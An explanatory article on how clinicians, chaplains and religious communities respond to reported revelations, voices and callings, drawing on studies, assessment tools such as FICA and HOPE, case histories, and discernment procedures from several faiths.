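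The psychiatrist's last remark was true and took no side on whether the patient was God, but it was evasive. The patient had asked why people did not believe him, and he left without an explanation or any discussion of what it was like to be disbelieved.

Another patient believed that certain people were causing her sickness. When she asked her psychiatrist about this, he replied, "What do you think I think?" She didn't engage with the question, so he said she had an illness that was fairly well under control. She asked whether that meant the people were not to blame, and he said, "That's not my opinion." He disagreed with her politely and briefly, but only after she had raised the subject repeatedly.

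McCabe and colleagues found that patients still pursued the subject when doctors avoided their questions. They repeated themselves, interrupted or saved their questions for the last minute. The study did not measure whether patients did worse when doctors avoided their questions. Only 52% of the patients approached agreed to take part, and the recordings are now about 25 years old.

### The technique

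*How to care for patients who have delusions with religious content* (2012), a guide for psychiatrists, noted that there were no established evidence-based guidelines for discussing religion with patients who have psychosis. The rest of this section therefore relies mostly on professional experience.

The first step is to listen, which sometimes takes patience. *Behavioral Health Basics for Chaplains* (Guest Lowery, 2018) describes a psychiatric patient called Jack who refused all treatment and sat alone in his room, praying for a miracle. Guest Lowery asked if she could just sit with him. Jack said he didn't want any lectures or sermons, so she sat across the room for 15 minutes without talking, then asked permission to come back. She did this every day until he spoke to her.

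Asking permission matters because some people don't want to discuss their religion with a professional. *Preferences for Religious and Spiritual Discussion in Saudi Psychiatric Care* surveyed outpatients at one centre. Most said they would accept a question about religion from their psychiatrist, but 9.9% preferred no discussion, and 18.3% thought it appropriate only if they raised the subject themselves. Reluctant patients most often wanted to keep their religion private or feared being misunderstood or judged. Someone who volunteers a revelation has already raised the subject but may not want to answer detailed questions about it, so an assistant can ask "Would you like to tell me more about that?", which is easy to refuse.

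The listener then asks what the experience was like and what it means to the person. Someone may describe what they heard in a single sentence but reveal, when asked what they make of it, that they think they are damned, forgiven or chosen. Guest Lowery, a chaplain, once saw a patient called Jane laughing and talking to nobody in the dayroom. She remarked that Jane had seemed at home, as if with old friends, and asked if this was why she didn't like her medication. Jane said it was, because the medicine made her friends go away and they were the only friends she had. Guest Lowery had learned why Jane kept stopping her treatment without having to argue about whether the friends were real.

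Next the listener reflects the feeling, which means putting the person's emotion into words so that they can confirm or correct it. The listener might say "You sound frightened," which describes only the person. Saying "It must be frightening that God is so angry with you" would also accept that God is angry. The listener can express the same sympathy without accepting this by saying "It must be frightening to feel that God is angry with you."

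Careful wording helps the listener leave the supernatural claim undecided. "The voice", "the message" and "what you saw" are usually safe descriptions. Saying "you believe" in every sentence can sound like cross-examination, so it is often better for the listener to say once that they don't know where the voice came from and then talk normally. The listener should also avoid adding to the story. If a woman says an angel visited her, the listener can ask what it looked like, since that is a question about her experience. Suggesting that it may have been Gabriel introduces a detail she didn't give.

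Finally, the listener asks what the person intends to do. "Is the voice asking you to do anything?" and "What are you planning to do next?" are useful questions even if the experience sounds harmless, because two people can hear the same message and act on it very differently. The listener can judge a plan without deciding where the message came from. For example, a chaplain who doesn't know whether God spoke to someone can still be certain that the person should not stop taking insulin.

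A therapist can work on a patient's actions without trying to change his religious beliefs. In *Many Will Come in My Name*, Fretheim (2015) retells a case reported by two Australian psychiatrists. "Bill" was a 44-year-old Catholic with schizoaffective disorder, which combines symptoms of schizophrenia with episodes of depression or mania. When his mood was high, he had grandiose ideas about God and campaigned against abortion, sometimes violently. His therapist didn't try to change his view of abortion, but they agreed that Bill would avoid direct action for his own safety and turn to constructive religious activities in a crisis. Bill also enjoyed teaching his psychiatrist about Catholicism.

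### Questions from spiritual assessment

Spiritual assessment gives clinicians prepared questions about a person's beliefs, practices, community and spiritual distress. The Association of Professional Chaplains (2023) distinguishes it from a spiritual history, which gathers information about someone's spiritual life and how it affects their ability to cope. An assessment involves deciding what to do, such as calling a chaplain. Many clinicians use the two terms loosely.

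One of the best-known tools is FICA, which the physician Christina Puchalski developed for doctors, nurses and other clinicians. Puchalski (2021), in *The FICA Spiritual History Tool*, gives questions under four headings:

- **Faith, belief, meaning:** "Do you consider yourself to be spiritual?" Does the patient have beliefs or practices that help with stress? "What gives your life meaning?"
- **Importance and influence:** How important is spirituality in the patient's life? Has it influenced how they look after their health or make decisions about treatment?
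- **Community:** "Are you part of a spiritual community?" Does the community support the patient, and how?
- **Address or action in care:** How would the patient like the clinician to deal with spiritual issues?

Clinicians ask the question about meaning whether or not the patient is religious. Puchalski tells them to use FICA as a guide for conversation rather than a checklist, and to refer patients to chaplains or spiritual directors when appropriate.

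In *Spirituality and Medical Practice* (2001), Anandarajah and Hight published a similar tool called HOPE. The clinician first asks about the patient's sources of hope, strength and comfort, which may have nothing to do with religion. Later questions cover organised religion, then personal spirituality and practices, and finally effects on medical care and end-of-life decisions. If a patient says that religion is not a comfort, the clinician can ask whether it ever was and, if so, what changed. The answer could reveal a painful break with a church that a question about current membership would miss.

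In *Evaluation of the HOPE spiritual assessment model*, Sleeth, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) found 63 publications that described using or evaluating HOPE, 59 of which supported its acceptability. Anandarajah, who created HOPE, co-wrote the review. The review reports common criticisms of all such tools, including that most centre on Jewish and Christian beliefs and that they seem unvalidated. Validation would matter a great deal if clinicians used the answers to decide who was psychotic, but neither FICA nor HOPE is meant for that, and it matters less for questions used only to start a conversation.

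The third set of questions is specifically for mental health care. DSM-5 comes with a Cultural Formulation Interview, which helps clinicians learn how patients understand their own problems, and one of its supplementary modules covers spirituality, religion and moral traditions. Its 16 questions fall into four groups. In paraphrase, the clinician asks:

- **Identity:** Which traditions does the person identify with or take part in? Do they belong to a congregation? What are their relatives' traditions?
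- **Role in life:** What part does the tradition play in daily and family life? What does the person do, such as praying or keeping dietary laws, how often, and how important is it to them?
- **Relationship to the problem:** Has the tradition helped them cope? Have they talked to a religious leader or anyone else in the community about the problem? Have reading, religious programmes or practices such as prayer helped?
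- **Stresses and conflicts:** Has anything about the tradition contributed to the problem? Has the person been distressed about their religious identity or practice, suffered discrimination, or come into conflict with others over religion?

A clinician can ask all of these questions while suspending judgment on whether God spoke. The answers also help the clinician judge how well an experience fits the person's culture. The last group is the most useful for a troubling revelation, because a person who has quarrelled with their whole congregation about a message may say so in response. None of the three tools includes direct questions about voices, visions or commands, so the clinician has to add them.

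### A randomised trial of spiritual assessment

In a randomised trial published in 2011, the psychiatrist Philippe Huguelet and colleagues tested spiritual assessment with stable outpatients in Geneva who had schizophrenia or similar disorders. They compared 40 patients who had the assessment with 38 who did not. Eight psychiatrists had 90 minutes of training and then interviewed some of their own patients about their religious history, practices and community, how religion affected their coping, and whether it fitted with their psychiatric care. After each interview, the psychiatrist discussed the patient with a supervising psychiatrist and a psychologist of religion. The control patients had only their usual treatment, and their psychiatrists avoided religion unless the patient brought it up.

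Patients tolerated the interviews well, and the psychiatrists did not think the assessment was inadvisable for any of them. The discussions led to treatment suggestions in about two thirds of cases. The most common was to support a patient's helpful religious coping, but some involved separating faith from delusion or putting a patient in touch with clergy.

Three months later, the assessment had made no difference to the two main outcomes, how reliably patients took their medication and how good their relationship with the psychiatrist was. Symptoms and social functioning did not differ between the groups. Patients who had been assessed were more willing to ask for help, and fewer of them missed appointments (3 of 40, compared with 10 of 38 in the control group). *How to care for patients who have delusions with religious content* mentions the better attendance but not the lack of effect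 on the main outcomes.

The attendance result may be due to chance, because the researchers compared the groups on many measures. The assessed patients also got extra attention, and their psychiatrists got extra supervision, either of which could have encouraged patients to come back. The psychiatrists were lukewarm, and some worried about straying into the work of chaplains. The trial is reasonable evidence that clinicians can ask stable psychotic patients about religion without upsetting them. It did not compare suspended judgment with confrontation or any other way of replying to a reported revelation.

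### The case of Tom

Tim Fretheim worked as a chaplain at a psychiatric hospital in British Columbia for people who had come into conflict with the law. One morning on the maximum-security ward, a man he had never met walked up to him, held out his hand and said he thought he was Jesus Christ. "Do you have any other handles?" Fretheim asked. The man told him his name, which Fretheim's article gives as Tom.

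Tom was there because his belief had directly motivated him to commit a crime. The doctor had to determine whether Tom had been mentally ill at the time, and was not very interested in who Tom thought he was. Fretheim, who believed Tom was delusional, was more interested in his life and religion.

Fretheim's question about other "handles" was quick and friendly. He didn't call Tom "Lord" or tell him he was wrong. Fretheim later realised that by shaking Tom's hand and learning his name, he had treated him first of all as a person. Tom's friends had drifted away and he had little hope of finding a girlfriend, so he probably had few ordinary conversations.

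Fretheim and Tom stayed in touch after Tom left hospital. Over coffee, Tom asked, "Why aren't they phoning me?" Fretheim asked who he meant. Tom meant world leaders. He thought they knew who he was and should be asking him to solve their problems. Fretheim's question helped him understand what was bothering Tom and showed him that the delusion had persisted. His article doesn't record what he said next.

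Several years after leaving hospital, Tom wanted to join a church, and Fretheim took the wish seriously. He advised Tom not to reveal his "identity" too quickly, but it was the first thing Tom mentioned when he walked in. The greeter simply showed him to a seat. Fretheim met the pastor several times to discuss how Tom could take part. Tom accepted some of the pastor's advice and refused some. He left after two years and tried a few other churches, but never stayed long.

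Fretheim's advice about Tom's identity is the most debatable part of the case. It was practical, since a newcomer who announces that he is Jesus will probably alarm people, and Tom could follow it without giving up his belief. But Tom might have concluded that Fretheim accepted that he was Jesus and just wanted him to keep it quiet for a while. Fretheim could have avoided this by saying, "People may be startled if you start with that. They'll want to get to know you first."

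Fretheim later read in a newspaper that a man was missing and presumed drowned, and that his car, registered in Tom's name, had been found by a bridge. The article doesn't indicate whether Tom's beliefs had anything to do with it, and one case can't show whether another approach would have saved him. Fretheim offered Tom respect, companionship and help finding a church, but this didn't cure his delusion, and contact with a chaplain was no substitute for treatment.

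### Collaborative questioning in cognitive therapy

Therapists who use cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis also avoid both colluding with a patient's belief and bluntly confronting it. But while a chaplain may be content to leave a belief as it is, a cognitive therapist hopes to reduce the distress or disruption it causes, often by helping the patient hold it less rigidly.

The therapist and the patient examine the belief together. They might begin with when it started and what was happening in the patient's life then. The therapist may ask the patient to rate how sure they are, from 0 to 100%, and to describe what supports the belief and what doesn't fit. They list other possible explanations, then look for a safe way to test them. The therapist tries not to push an answer, because patients are more likely to take a doubt seriously if they arrived at it themselves.

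Tom's complaint that world leaders hadn't telephoned him would have been a good place to start, because he had noticed for himself that this didn't fit with their knowing he was Jesus. A cognitive therapist might have asked, "What do you think could explain that?" and helped him consider several answers, including that the leaders did not think he was Jesus. A therapist who supplied that answer immediately would probably have started an argument.

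A request for evidence isn't always collaborative. McCabe and colleagues filmed a patient who thought that jealous people had made her ill. She asked her psychiatrist, "You believe that?" He smiled, and her husband laughed. The psychiatrist asked whether she meant some kind of black magic and then whether she had any proof. She said she had been to somebody who told her so, and he said "okay". He hadn't answered her question, and they did not go on to examine how that person could have known.

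Testing works better for some religious claims than for others. If a man says God will end a drought on Friday, he and his therapist can agree in advance what they will conclude if it doesn't rain. If he says God forgave him during the night, there is nothing to test. The therapist can still ask how the belief affects him, and may find no reason to change it. A therapist who tried to weaken it would be treating his religion as the problem.

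Therapists also use normalisation, which means explaining that voices and other unusual experiences are fairly common and often follow stress or lost sleep. This can reduce the patient's fear and shame while leaving open whose voice they heard.

### How other people's reactions matter

Friends and relatives usually hear about a revelation before any professional does. The psychologist Charles Heriot-Maitland and colleagues studied whether the reactions of friends and relatives help explain why some people with unusual experiences become patients and others don't. The British Psychological Society's *Psychosis isn't always pathological* (2011) describes their interviews with 12 people, whose experiences included visions from God, voices and a feeling that something had taken over their body. Six were patients of psychosis services in south-east England. The other six had no contact with services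 about their experiences, and the researchers found them through networks for people interested in spiritual or psychic phenomena.

The patients' and non-patients' experiences were too similar to tell the groups apart. In both groups, the experiences began after a period of negative emotion, usually with isolation and deep thought about the meaning of life. The non-patients knew more about non-medical explanations and saw their experiences as temporary and desirable, and the people close to them agreed. The patients had encountered medical interpretations that dismissed what the experiences meant to them, and they found it harder to accept them and fit them into their lives.

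Heriot-Maitland and colleagues concluded that whether an experience becomes a clinical problem depends on the person's circumstances and relationships, not on the experience itself, but twelve interviews can't establish that. People who join a spiritual network are likely to have friends who accept spiritual explanations, so the way the researchers recruited the non-patients may have produced much of the difference between them and the patients. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a person who is becoming seriously ill will alarm their family more than someone who is coping well. The researchers called for larger, quantitative studies.

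Even if supportive reactions help, the study can't show which part of them helped. The non-patients' friends shared a positive view of the experience, which goes beyond suspending judgment. Their calmness may have been enough, or their agreement may have mattered too. It makes sense for a professional to be calm and interested, since this carries little obvious risk. Agreement is riskier, because words that comfort a healthy person could strengthen someone else's delusion.

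### "Do you believe me?"

This question is difficult because it can mean several things. The person may be asking whether the listener thinks they are lying, whether they really heard something, whether it came from God, or whether the listener will help them carry out the message. A single yes or no can't answer all of these accurately.

Al Taher, Fox and Wilson (2023), in *Spiritual understandings of psychosis*, interviewed six chaplains from different faiths who worked in the UK's National Health Service. One of them, Mick, had a good way of separating whether people were sincere from whether the events they described had happened. When people told him about their experiences, he said he believed them "in terms of their undoubted sincerity". He explained that he could not know everything, and that his not knowing whether something had happened didn't mean it couldn't have.

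Another chaplain, Jerrod, was less careful. The researchers showed the chaplains a fictional case in which a woman called Hannah thinks her neighbours have cursed her and may be poisoning her food. She has stopped eating and has had suicidal thoughts. Jerrod imagined acknowledging her suicidal feelings and the curse, then telling her, "we believe what you're saying, Hannah". He meant to accept her and not push her away, but Hannah could reasonably conclude that a chaplain had confirmed the curse, and perhaps the poisoning.

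An honest answer depends on what the listener actually thinks, so no single script works for everyone.

| What the listener thinks | An honest reply |
|---|---|
| They don't know whether it was God | "I believe you heard it, and I can see how much it has shaken you. I don't know whether it was God." |
| God speaks to people, but they are unsure about this message | "I do believe God speaks to people. I can't tell you whether this was God." |
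| There is no God | "I'm not religious, so I don't think of it that way. But I don't think you're making it up, and I'd like to understand what it meant to you." |
| The person is probably ill | "I believe you're telling me the truth about what you heard. I think an illness may be causing it, and I'd like us to get that checked." |

The first two replies leave the source undecided. The other two give the listener's real opinion, because the person has asked for it, and then continue the conversation. Fretheim did something similar when a patient said that rattling shutters meant God was displeased with him. He replied that he didn't doubt that God spoke to the patient and cared about his behaviour, but thought the shutters "might be your schizophrenia talking". The patient smiled and accepted this. Fretheim could say the first part sincerely because he was a Christian, but an atheist psychiatrist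 who said it would be lying.

### Is suspended judgment honest?

One objection to suspending judgment is that it is often a pretence. A psychiatrist who is sure that a patient is psychotic may ask gentle, open questions as if the matter were undecided. If the patient later learns what the psychiatrist thought, they may feel tricked and trust the next clinician less.

Withholding an opinion isn't lying. Teachers, mediators and doctors do it routinely, and few people feel deceived when a doctor doesn't mention how they vote. Chaplains also have a good reason to do it, since Guest Lowery warns that people with active mental disorders can be highly suggestible and may mimic a chaplain's opinions. A patient might then renounce a vision to please the chaplain without understanding the experience any better.

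This defence works only if the person can get a straight answer by asking and the listener never claims to be undecided when they aren't. A psychiatrist who recommends antipsychotic medication can't stay silent about illness, because the patient needs to know what the medicine is for. The psychiatrist might say, "I think you have an illness, and this medicine treats it. I can't tell you whether God has also been present in what you've been through."

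Critics can also object that suspending judgment implicitly affirms the belief. Someone who is already certain may take any interest as agreement, especially if everyone else has told them they are wrong. Fretheim quotes another mental health chaplain, Janet Foggie, who decided that to work with religious delusions she had to leave "the skeptical team" and join the patient's side. She listens and doesn't immediately contradict patients. This may well win their trust, but a patient who thinks she has joined their side could easily conclude that she shares their belief.

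The best way to avoid being misunderstood is to state the uncertainty early and plainly, for example, "I wasn't there, and I can't tell where the voice came from." The listener should also correct any misunderstandings that arise. If the person later says, "The chaplain agrees with me," the chaplain can answer, "I said I didn't know, and I still don't." Some people will hear agreement anyway. If each conversation leaves someone more certain or more preoccupied, the listener should stop exploring the message and talk about sleep, food, family or the next appointment. Changing the subject is not evasive if the listener explains why.

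Believers may have the opposite complaint. In a church where people expect to hear from God, "I don't know whether it was God" can sound like a polite no. Suspending judgment is therefore not fully neutral, and chaplains don't always manage it. Al Taher and colleagues also asked their six chaplains about Nadeen, a fictional teacher who talks to her dead father for an hour a day and finds it comforting. Three saw no harm in it. The other three thought she needed help, largely because their own faiths taught that the dead do not talk to the living. One of them said he would explain his religion's teachings about death to her, which would mean he was no longer suspending judgment.

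Suspending judgment is also most honest when it covers only what the listener can't know. The curse Hannah fears is supernatural, but whether her food is poisoned is an ordinary question of fact. A chaplain could tell her, "I don't know what to say about the curse. I've seen nothing to suggest that anyone has poisoned your food, and I'm worried that you aren't eating." Tom's belief is harder because it is religious, but a Christian chaplain would hardly be undecided about it. If Tom had asked Fretheim directly whether he was Jesus, an honest reply would have been, "No, I don't think you are. But I like having coffee with you, and I'd still like to help you find a church."

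## How religious communities test a revelation or a calling

A chaplain can leave open whether God spoke to someone, but a person who thinks God wants them to become a priest has to decide what to do about it, and so does the church that would ordain them. Many religious communities have procedures for making such decisions. Christians usually call this process discernment.

A clinician making a diagnosis wants to know whether a person is ill, while a community practising discernment wants to know whether a message or calling comes from God and whether anyone should act on it. Being turned down by a church is therefore no sign of illness. A church could rightly turn down a man in excellent mental health who wants to be a priest mainly because he enjoys being looked up to. It may also accept the calling of a woman whose medicine keeps her bipolar disorder under control.

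### Ignatius of Loyola's rules

Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits in the sixteenth century, wrote *The Spiritual Exercises of St. Ignatius of Loyola* (1914 translation) as a manual for people leading others through a retreat of about thirty days. Many spiritual directors still use it. Ignatius assumes that both good and evil spirits stir people's thoughts and feelings. The person on retreat learns to notice these thoughts and feelings and work out where they lead.

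Ignatius calls an inner movement consolation when it increases faith, hope and love and draws the person towards God. Consolation includes joy and peace, but also tears over one's sins. Desolation is the opposite, a state in which the person feels dark, restless, hopeless and cut off from God. Feeling good isn't necessarily consolation, since Ignatius thought that people going from one serious sin to the next would find evil pleasant and feel God's influence as a bad conscience.

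Ignatius's best-known rule is never to change a decision during desolation. Someone who decided last week, while at peace, to enter a monastery should not drop the plan tonight because he feels abandoned. He should pray more, examine himself and be patient. Ignatius also advised directors to warn a fervent retreatant against hasty promises or vows, particularly if the retreatant has an unsteady character.

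Ignatius believed that good feelings can also mislead, because an evil spirit can begin with holy thoughts and gradually lead a devout person towards bad ones. He therefore tells people to check the beginning, middle and end of a train of thought. Suppose a woman at prayer feels a surge of love for the poor and decides to open a shelter, but by evening she is angry with everyone in her parish who has done less. By Ignatius's rule, something has gone wrong along the way, even though the first thought was good.

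Another of Ignatius's rules separates an experience from the plans that follow it. He believed that God sometimes gives consolation without any preceding cause, and that there is no deceit in it. But the person stays warm and elated afterwards, and may then form plans that did not come directly from God. Ignatius therefore advised examining those plans carefully before acting on them. For example, a man could be right that God comforted him but mistaken when he later concludes that God wants him to sell his house.

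Ignatius also distrusted secrecy. He compared the evil spirit to a seducer who wants a woman to keep his words from her father or husband, and he advised people to tell a good confessor or another experienced person what they were experiencing.

Ignatius thought the director should stay neutral during a retreat, standing "in the centre like a balance" and leaving God to deal with the retreatant directly. The director should not push the person towards a vow or away from it, though outside a retreat Ignatius thought it right to encourage suitable people to join a religious order. This neutrality covers only choices between acceptable options. The retreatant may not consider anything that is wrong in itself or that the Church forbids, and someone who has already married or become a priest cannot reopen that choice.

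Ignatius describes three situations in which a person can choose well:

1. God moves the person so strongly that they cannot doubt what to do. His examples are St Paul and St Matthew.
2. The person learns what to do from repeated experience of consolation and desolation.
3. The person is calm and uses reason. They try to want neither option more than the other, list the advantages and disadvantages of both, see which way reason inclines, and offer the decision to God for confirmation. They can also imagine what they would advise a stranger to do, or what they would wish they had chosen when they come to die.

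The weakness of the first situation is that a person in a manic episode may also be unable to doubt. Ignatius offers no separate test for this situation, although his warnings about hasty vows and about plans made in the glow of consolation would slow many people down.

### Quaker clearness committees

Quakers believe that God can guide anyone directly, and in Britain they have no clergy to rule on whether someone has understood that guidance correctly. According to *Michael Sheeran* (2003), a set of notes on a history of Quaker decision-making, reliance on individual guidance led some early Quakers to extremes, including the messianic James Nayler, and this worsened the persecution of all Quakers. George Fox, the movement's founder, then began to organise meetings for local affairs.

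A clearness committee is a small group that helps one person think through a decision. Quakers first used such meetings for couples who wanted to marry, to make sure neither had a prior commitment. *The Clearness Committee*, by the American writer Parker Palmer, describes a modern version. The person seeking clearness first sets out the problem, its background and any hunches about what lies ahead. The meeting lasts two hours and starts in silence, which the person breaks to explain the problem in no more than fifteen minutes.

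After that, the members may speak to the person only to ask honest, open questions. They can't give advice, recommend a book or describe what they did in the same situation. By Palmer's test, a question is open if the questioner could not possibly anticipate the answer. "What did you mean when you said 'frustrated'?" passes, while "Didn't you feel angry?" does not, because it supplies the emotion. The person may decline to answer any question. Members also avoid joking, comforting, reassuring and filling silences.

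About fifteen minutes before the end, the person can let members repeat back what they have heard, but members still may not give advice. Members spend the last five minutes affirming the person's strengths. Afterwards, nobody may raise the problem with the person unless the person asks.

Quakers in Britain's *Clearness* (2012) is a little less strict. It recommends a group of five or six, in which members with strong feelings about the matter say so at the start, since hidden bias tends to affect the questions. Relaxed discussion may follow the questions, though still without advice, and nobody should press the person to decide.

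The questions-only rule protects people from meddling, but it also prevents the committee from telling anyone they are mistaken. Palmer accepts this because he believes each person has an inner teacher and that no outside authority can settle life's deepest questions. He also warns that the method is not for extremely fragile people or extremely delicate problems. A member who hears that someone plans to give their savings to a self-proclaimed prophet would need to break the rule.

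Quakers have a separate procedure in which a group does judge a calling. When a member believes God is asking them to take up a task, Quakers call this a concern. The British Quakers' book of guidance, *Quaker faith & practice* (section 13.05), suggests that the member first ask themselves tough questions, including whether they really want someone else to do the work. They should then consult experienced members, particularly those who may see the problem differently, and bring the concern to their local or area meeting.

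Members of the Quaker meeting question the Friend about the concern, and the Friend normally leaves while they consider it. They can recognise the concern as religiously valid, adopt it as their own, pay for the work or refer the concern to a wider meeting. They can also decline. Their book of guidance warns them that it is no kindness to endorse something just because a friend is enthusiastic about it.

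### The Vatican's 2024 norms

Reported apparitions and messages can attract thousands of pilgrims, so the Catholic Church has a much more formal procedure for them. The Vatican office responsible for doctrine revised it in the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Norms for Proceeding in the Discernment of Alleged Supernatural Phenomena* (2024). It works as follows:

1. The local bishop gathers information and makes no public statement in favour of the event. If those involved can manage it themselves and it poses no danger to the community, he consults the dicastery and goes no further, but keeps watching.
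2. Otherwise he may open an investigation. He appoints a commission with at least one theologian, one expert in church law and one expert suited to the case. None of them may have any involvement with the people or events.
3. The commission hears witnesses under oath and has specialists examine any objects. A confessor may not reveal what the visionary said in confession, and a spiritual director needs the visionary's written permission to testify.
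4. The bishop weighs the evidence and proposes one of six conclusions.
5. The dicastery approves or rejects his proposal. He announces the result and continues to watch what happens.

| Conclusion | What it means |
|---|---|
| *Nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way") | There are many signs of the Holy Spirit at work and no serious problems so far. The bishop may promote the devotion. |
| *Prae oculis habeatur* ("keep it in view") | There are important good signs, but also confusion or possible risks. The bishop talks with those involved and may need to correct the teaching. |
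| *Curatur* ("it is being tended") | There are significant problems, but the devotion has spread widely and done some good. The bishop does not ban or encourage it, and tries to redirect it. |
| *Sub mandato* ("under mandate") | The event itself is rich in good elements, but a person or group is misusing it, for example for money. The bishop takes charge. |
| *Prohibetur et obstruatur* ("forbidden and blocked") | The risks are very serious. The bishop publicly forbids adherence and explains why. |
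| *Declaratio de non supernaturalitate* ("declaration that it is not supernatural") | Concrete evidence shows this, such as a visionary's admission of lying. |

None of the six is a declaration that the event was supernatural. Only the pope can authorise a procedure that might end in one. Even after a *nihil obstat*, Catholics don't have to believe in the apparition, because the Church teaches that God's public revelation was complete in Christ. The Church thus suspends judgment about the source, much as a chaplain does, but still decides what people may do.

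The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith made this change partly because the old procedure was slow. It had officially resolved no more than six cases since 1950. One case from the 1950s took about seventy years. The bishop ruled in 1956 that the apparitions were not supernatural, and the Vatican agreed. A later bishop declared them supernatural in 2002, and the Vatican had another bishop restore the negative judgment in 2020.

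The bishop applies several criteria together. He looks for honesty, mental balance, humility and obedience to church authority in the visionary, and for messages that agree with Catholic teaching. It also helps if the event was unpredictable and led to prayer, charity and conversions. Doctrinal errors, a divisive spirit, a search for profit or fame, seriously immoral acts and signs of psychological disturbance count against the visionary. Under the norms, using supernatural claims to control or abuse people is especially grave.

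An error in the message does not automatically discredit the whole experience. The visionary may have added something of their own without realising it. A bishop can therefore correct part of a message without calling the person dishonest or ill.

### Selection for ordination

Churches also have to decide about ordinary callings. Church of England (2017) guidance for those running an earlier selection process described it as more like a pilgrimage of discovery than an examination. The present process includes a good deal of examination. The Diocese of Leeds warns candidates in *An outline of the discernment process* that the process can take at least a year.

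A candidate for ordination in the Church of England first talks to a local priest or chaplain, then to a diocesan director of ordinands, who explores the calling with them over many conversations. The director asks about sensitive matters such as debt, addiction and intimate relationships, and the candidate also has a psychotherapy assessment. Criminal-record checks and safeguarding training come before the national stages. According to the Church's current outline, the first national stage is six online conversations of 15 to 20 minutes, mainly about what the candidate knows and can do.

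The Diocese of Southwark's *Stage 2 Discernment Panel* (2022) describes the next stage, which takes two days. Up to seven candidates discuss a typical parish problem for 45 minutes while four advisers watch. Partway through, an adviser introduces new information that forces the group to think again. Each candidate then writes up to 500 words about their own part in the discussion. They also have two interviews of about 75 minutes, each with a pair of advisers.

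The advisers look for six qualities: love for God, call to ministry, love for people, wisdom, fruitfulness and potential. Only one of these is about the call itself. A candidate may describe a moving experience of God's voice and still do badly because they cannot handle conflict or keep proper boundaries.

The advisers can recommend training, recommend it with suggested preparation, make it conditional on further learning, judge the candidate not yet ready, or advise against training. The bishop makes the final decision. When advisers advise against training, they leave open that God may be calling the person to something else.

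Lovell (2025), in *Discerning God in the Process*, interviewed candidates and directors of ordinands in the first year of this system. Many candidates found the process gruelling, but several said it had strengthened or clarified their sense of calling. These accounts may not be typical, because people the process had hurt or discouraged may have dropped out before she could interview them. Lovell also found little earlier research on how such selection works.

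### Jewish and Islamic tests of prophecy and dreams

The Hebrew Bible gives two tests for prophets in Deuteronomy. A prediction that fails did not come from God. Even if a prophet's or dreamer's sign comes true, the Israelites must ignore him if he then urges them to worship other gods.

The twelfth-century scholar Maimonides turned these tests into a fuller procedure in the *Mishneh Torah*, his code of Jewish law. A would-be prophet must already be wise and self-controlled. The community repeatedly asks him to predict events. If even a small detail fails to come true, he is a false prophet. Predictions of disaster are an exception, since God may relent. A prophet is also false, whatever wonders he performs, if he claims that God has permanently changed a commandment or told him which side is right in a legal dispute. Rabbinic tradition holds that prophecy ended in antiquity, so these tests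 are now largely theoretical.

Muslims believe that Muhammad was the last prophet and that no later message can change God's law, but many think God still sends true dreams. *Sahih Muslim*, a ninth-century collection of reports about Muhammad that Sunni Muslims regard as highly reliable, says he distinguished good dreams from God, distressing dreams from Satan, and dreams that come from a person's own thoughts. He advised people to tell a good dream only to those they love. After a bad one, they should ask God for protection and tell nobody, and the dream will not harm them. Ignatius gave almost the opposite advice, to reveal dark thoughts, although he was worried about temptations that a person might act on.

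The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi discussed a man who dreams that Muhammad tells him Ramadan begins tomorrow, when nobody has sighted the new moon. Al-Nawawi ruled that neither the dreamer nor anyone else should begin the fast because of the dream. He reasoned that a sleeping person can't be relied on to take in a message accurately. He did not accuse the man of lying or deny that he had seen Muhammad.

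### The ancestral calling in southern Africa

Many people in southern Africa believe that an ancestor can call a descendant to become a traditional healer. The calling often begins with illness, disturbing dreams or voices. Customs vary, but typically an established healer confirms that these are signs of a calling and then trains the person, in a process called *ukuthwasa* in Zulu and Xhosa. Training may take months or years, during which the teacher can observe the trainee and may set tests such as finding a hidden object.

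People who follow the tradition see the ancestral illness as a gift despite the distress. Suffering at the start doesn't count against the calling, though it might in a clinic. They also don't think the person is free to decline the calling, and the family may expect the trouble to continue until the person accepts.

In *Gauteng mental healthcare providers' understanding of cultural and religious illnesses* (2025), Mathapo-Thobakgale, Mulaudzi and Ngunyulu asked nine psychiatric nurses and three psychiatrists at two South African institutions how they understood such experiences. Their answers fell into four groups: mental illness, a genuine ancestral calling, demonic power, and something psychiatry has not classified.

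Some participants gave more than one of these answers. One nurse said there was no spirit possession and that high dopamine could cause the symptoms, but she also described people who needed to take up a great-grandfather's work as a healer. A psychiatrist described patients' ancestral voices as something "in their mind" but said she and her colleagues usually saw *ukuthwasa*. Another psychiatrist thought many people who said a spirit possessed them were not ill, because they did not meet the criteria for any disorder.

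The study can't show how common each view is. It covered only 12 people, chosen because they were willing to discuss the subject, and its questions treated callings, possession and witchcraft as one category. It does show that a patient's experience may get a different name depending on who is on duty.

Mathapo-Thobakgale and colleagues recommend referring patients to traditional healers or faith healers when psychiatric treatment does not work. Treatment failure is a poor test of a calling, because treatment also fails for many people with schizophrenia, and a person with a real calling might sleep better on medication. Letting patients see a trusted healer alongside the psychiatrist from the start would make more sense, if they want this and neither tells them to abandon the other's care.

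### What the procedures share

Five features recur across these traditions, though none of them is universal.

| Feature | Examples | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Ignatius's ban on changing course in desolation; a year or more of ordination selection; a healer's long training | The Vatican sped up its procedure because decades of uncertainty had confused people |
| Other people's judgment | Vatican commissions, Quaker meetings, ordination panels, the healer who confirms a calling | Members of a clearness committee may not give an opinion |
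| Consistency with accepted teaching | Maimonides on commandments; al-Nawawi on Ramadan; Catholic doctrine | Palmer's clearness committee has no doctrinal test |
| Effects on conduct | Charity and honesty in Vatican cases; the group exercise for ordination candidates | Maimonides also required accurate predictions |
| Humility | A Vatican criterion; the Quaker advice to consider that one may be mistaken | A trainee healer may have to submit to a teacher but not to doubt the calling |

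Several of these features make sense even to someone who does not believe in God. A person who waits may see a mood pass, and other people may notice arrogance or exhaustion that the person can't see. Consistency with teaching can show that a message fits a religion, but it is evidence of truth only for people who already accept that religion.

The traditions disagree about who makes the final decision, which Palmer leaves to the individual and the Church of England leaves to the bishop. They also disagree about whether a good calling brings peace. Ignatius expected God's influence to feel gentle to people who were growing in goodness, but a calling from the ancestors may make someone ill. A listener who treats calm as the sign of a true calling is therefore using one tradition's test and could misjudge someone from another.

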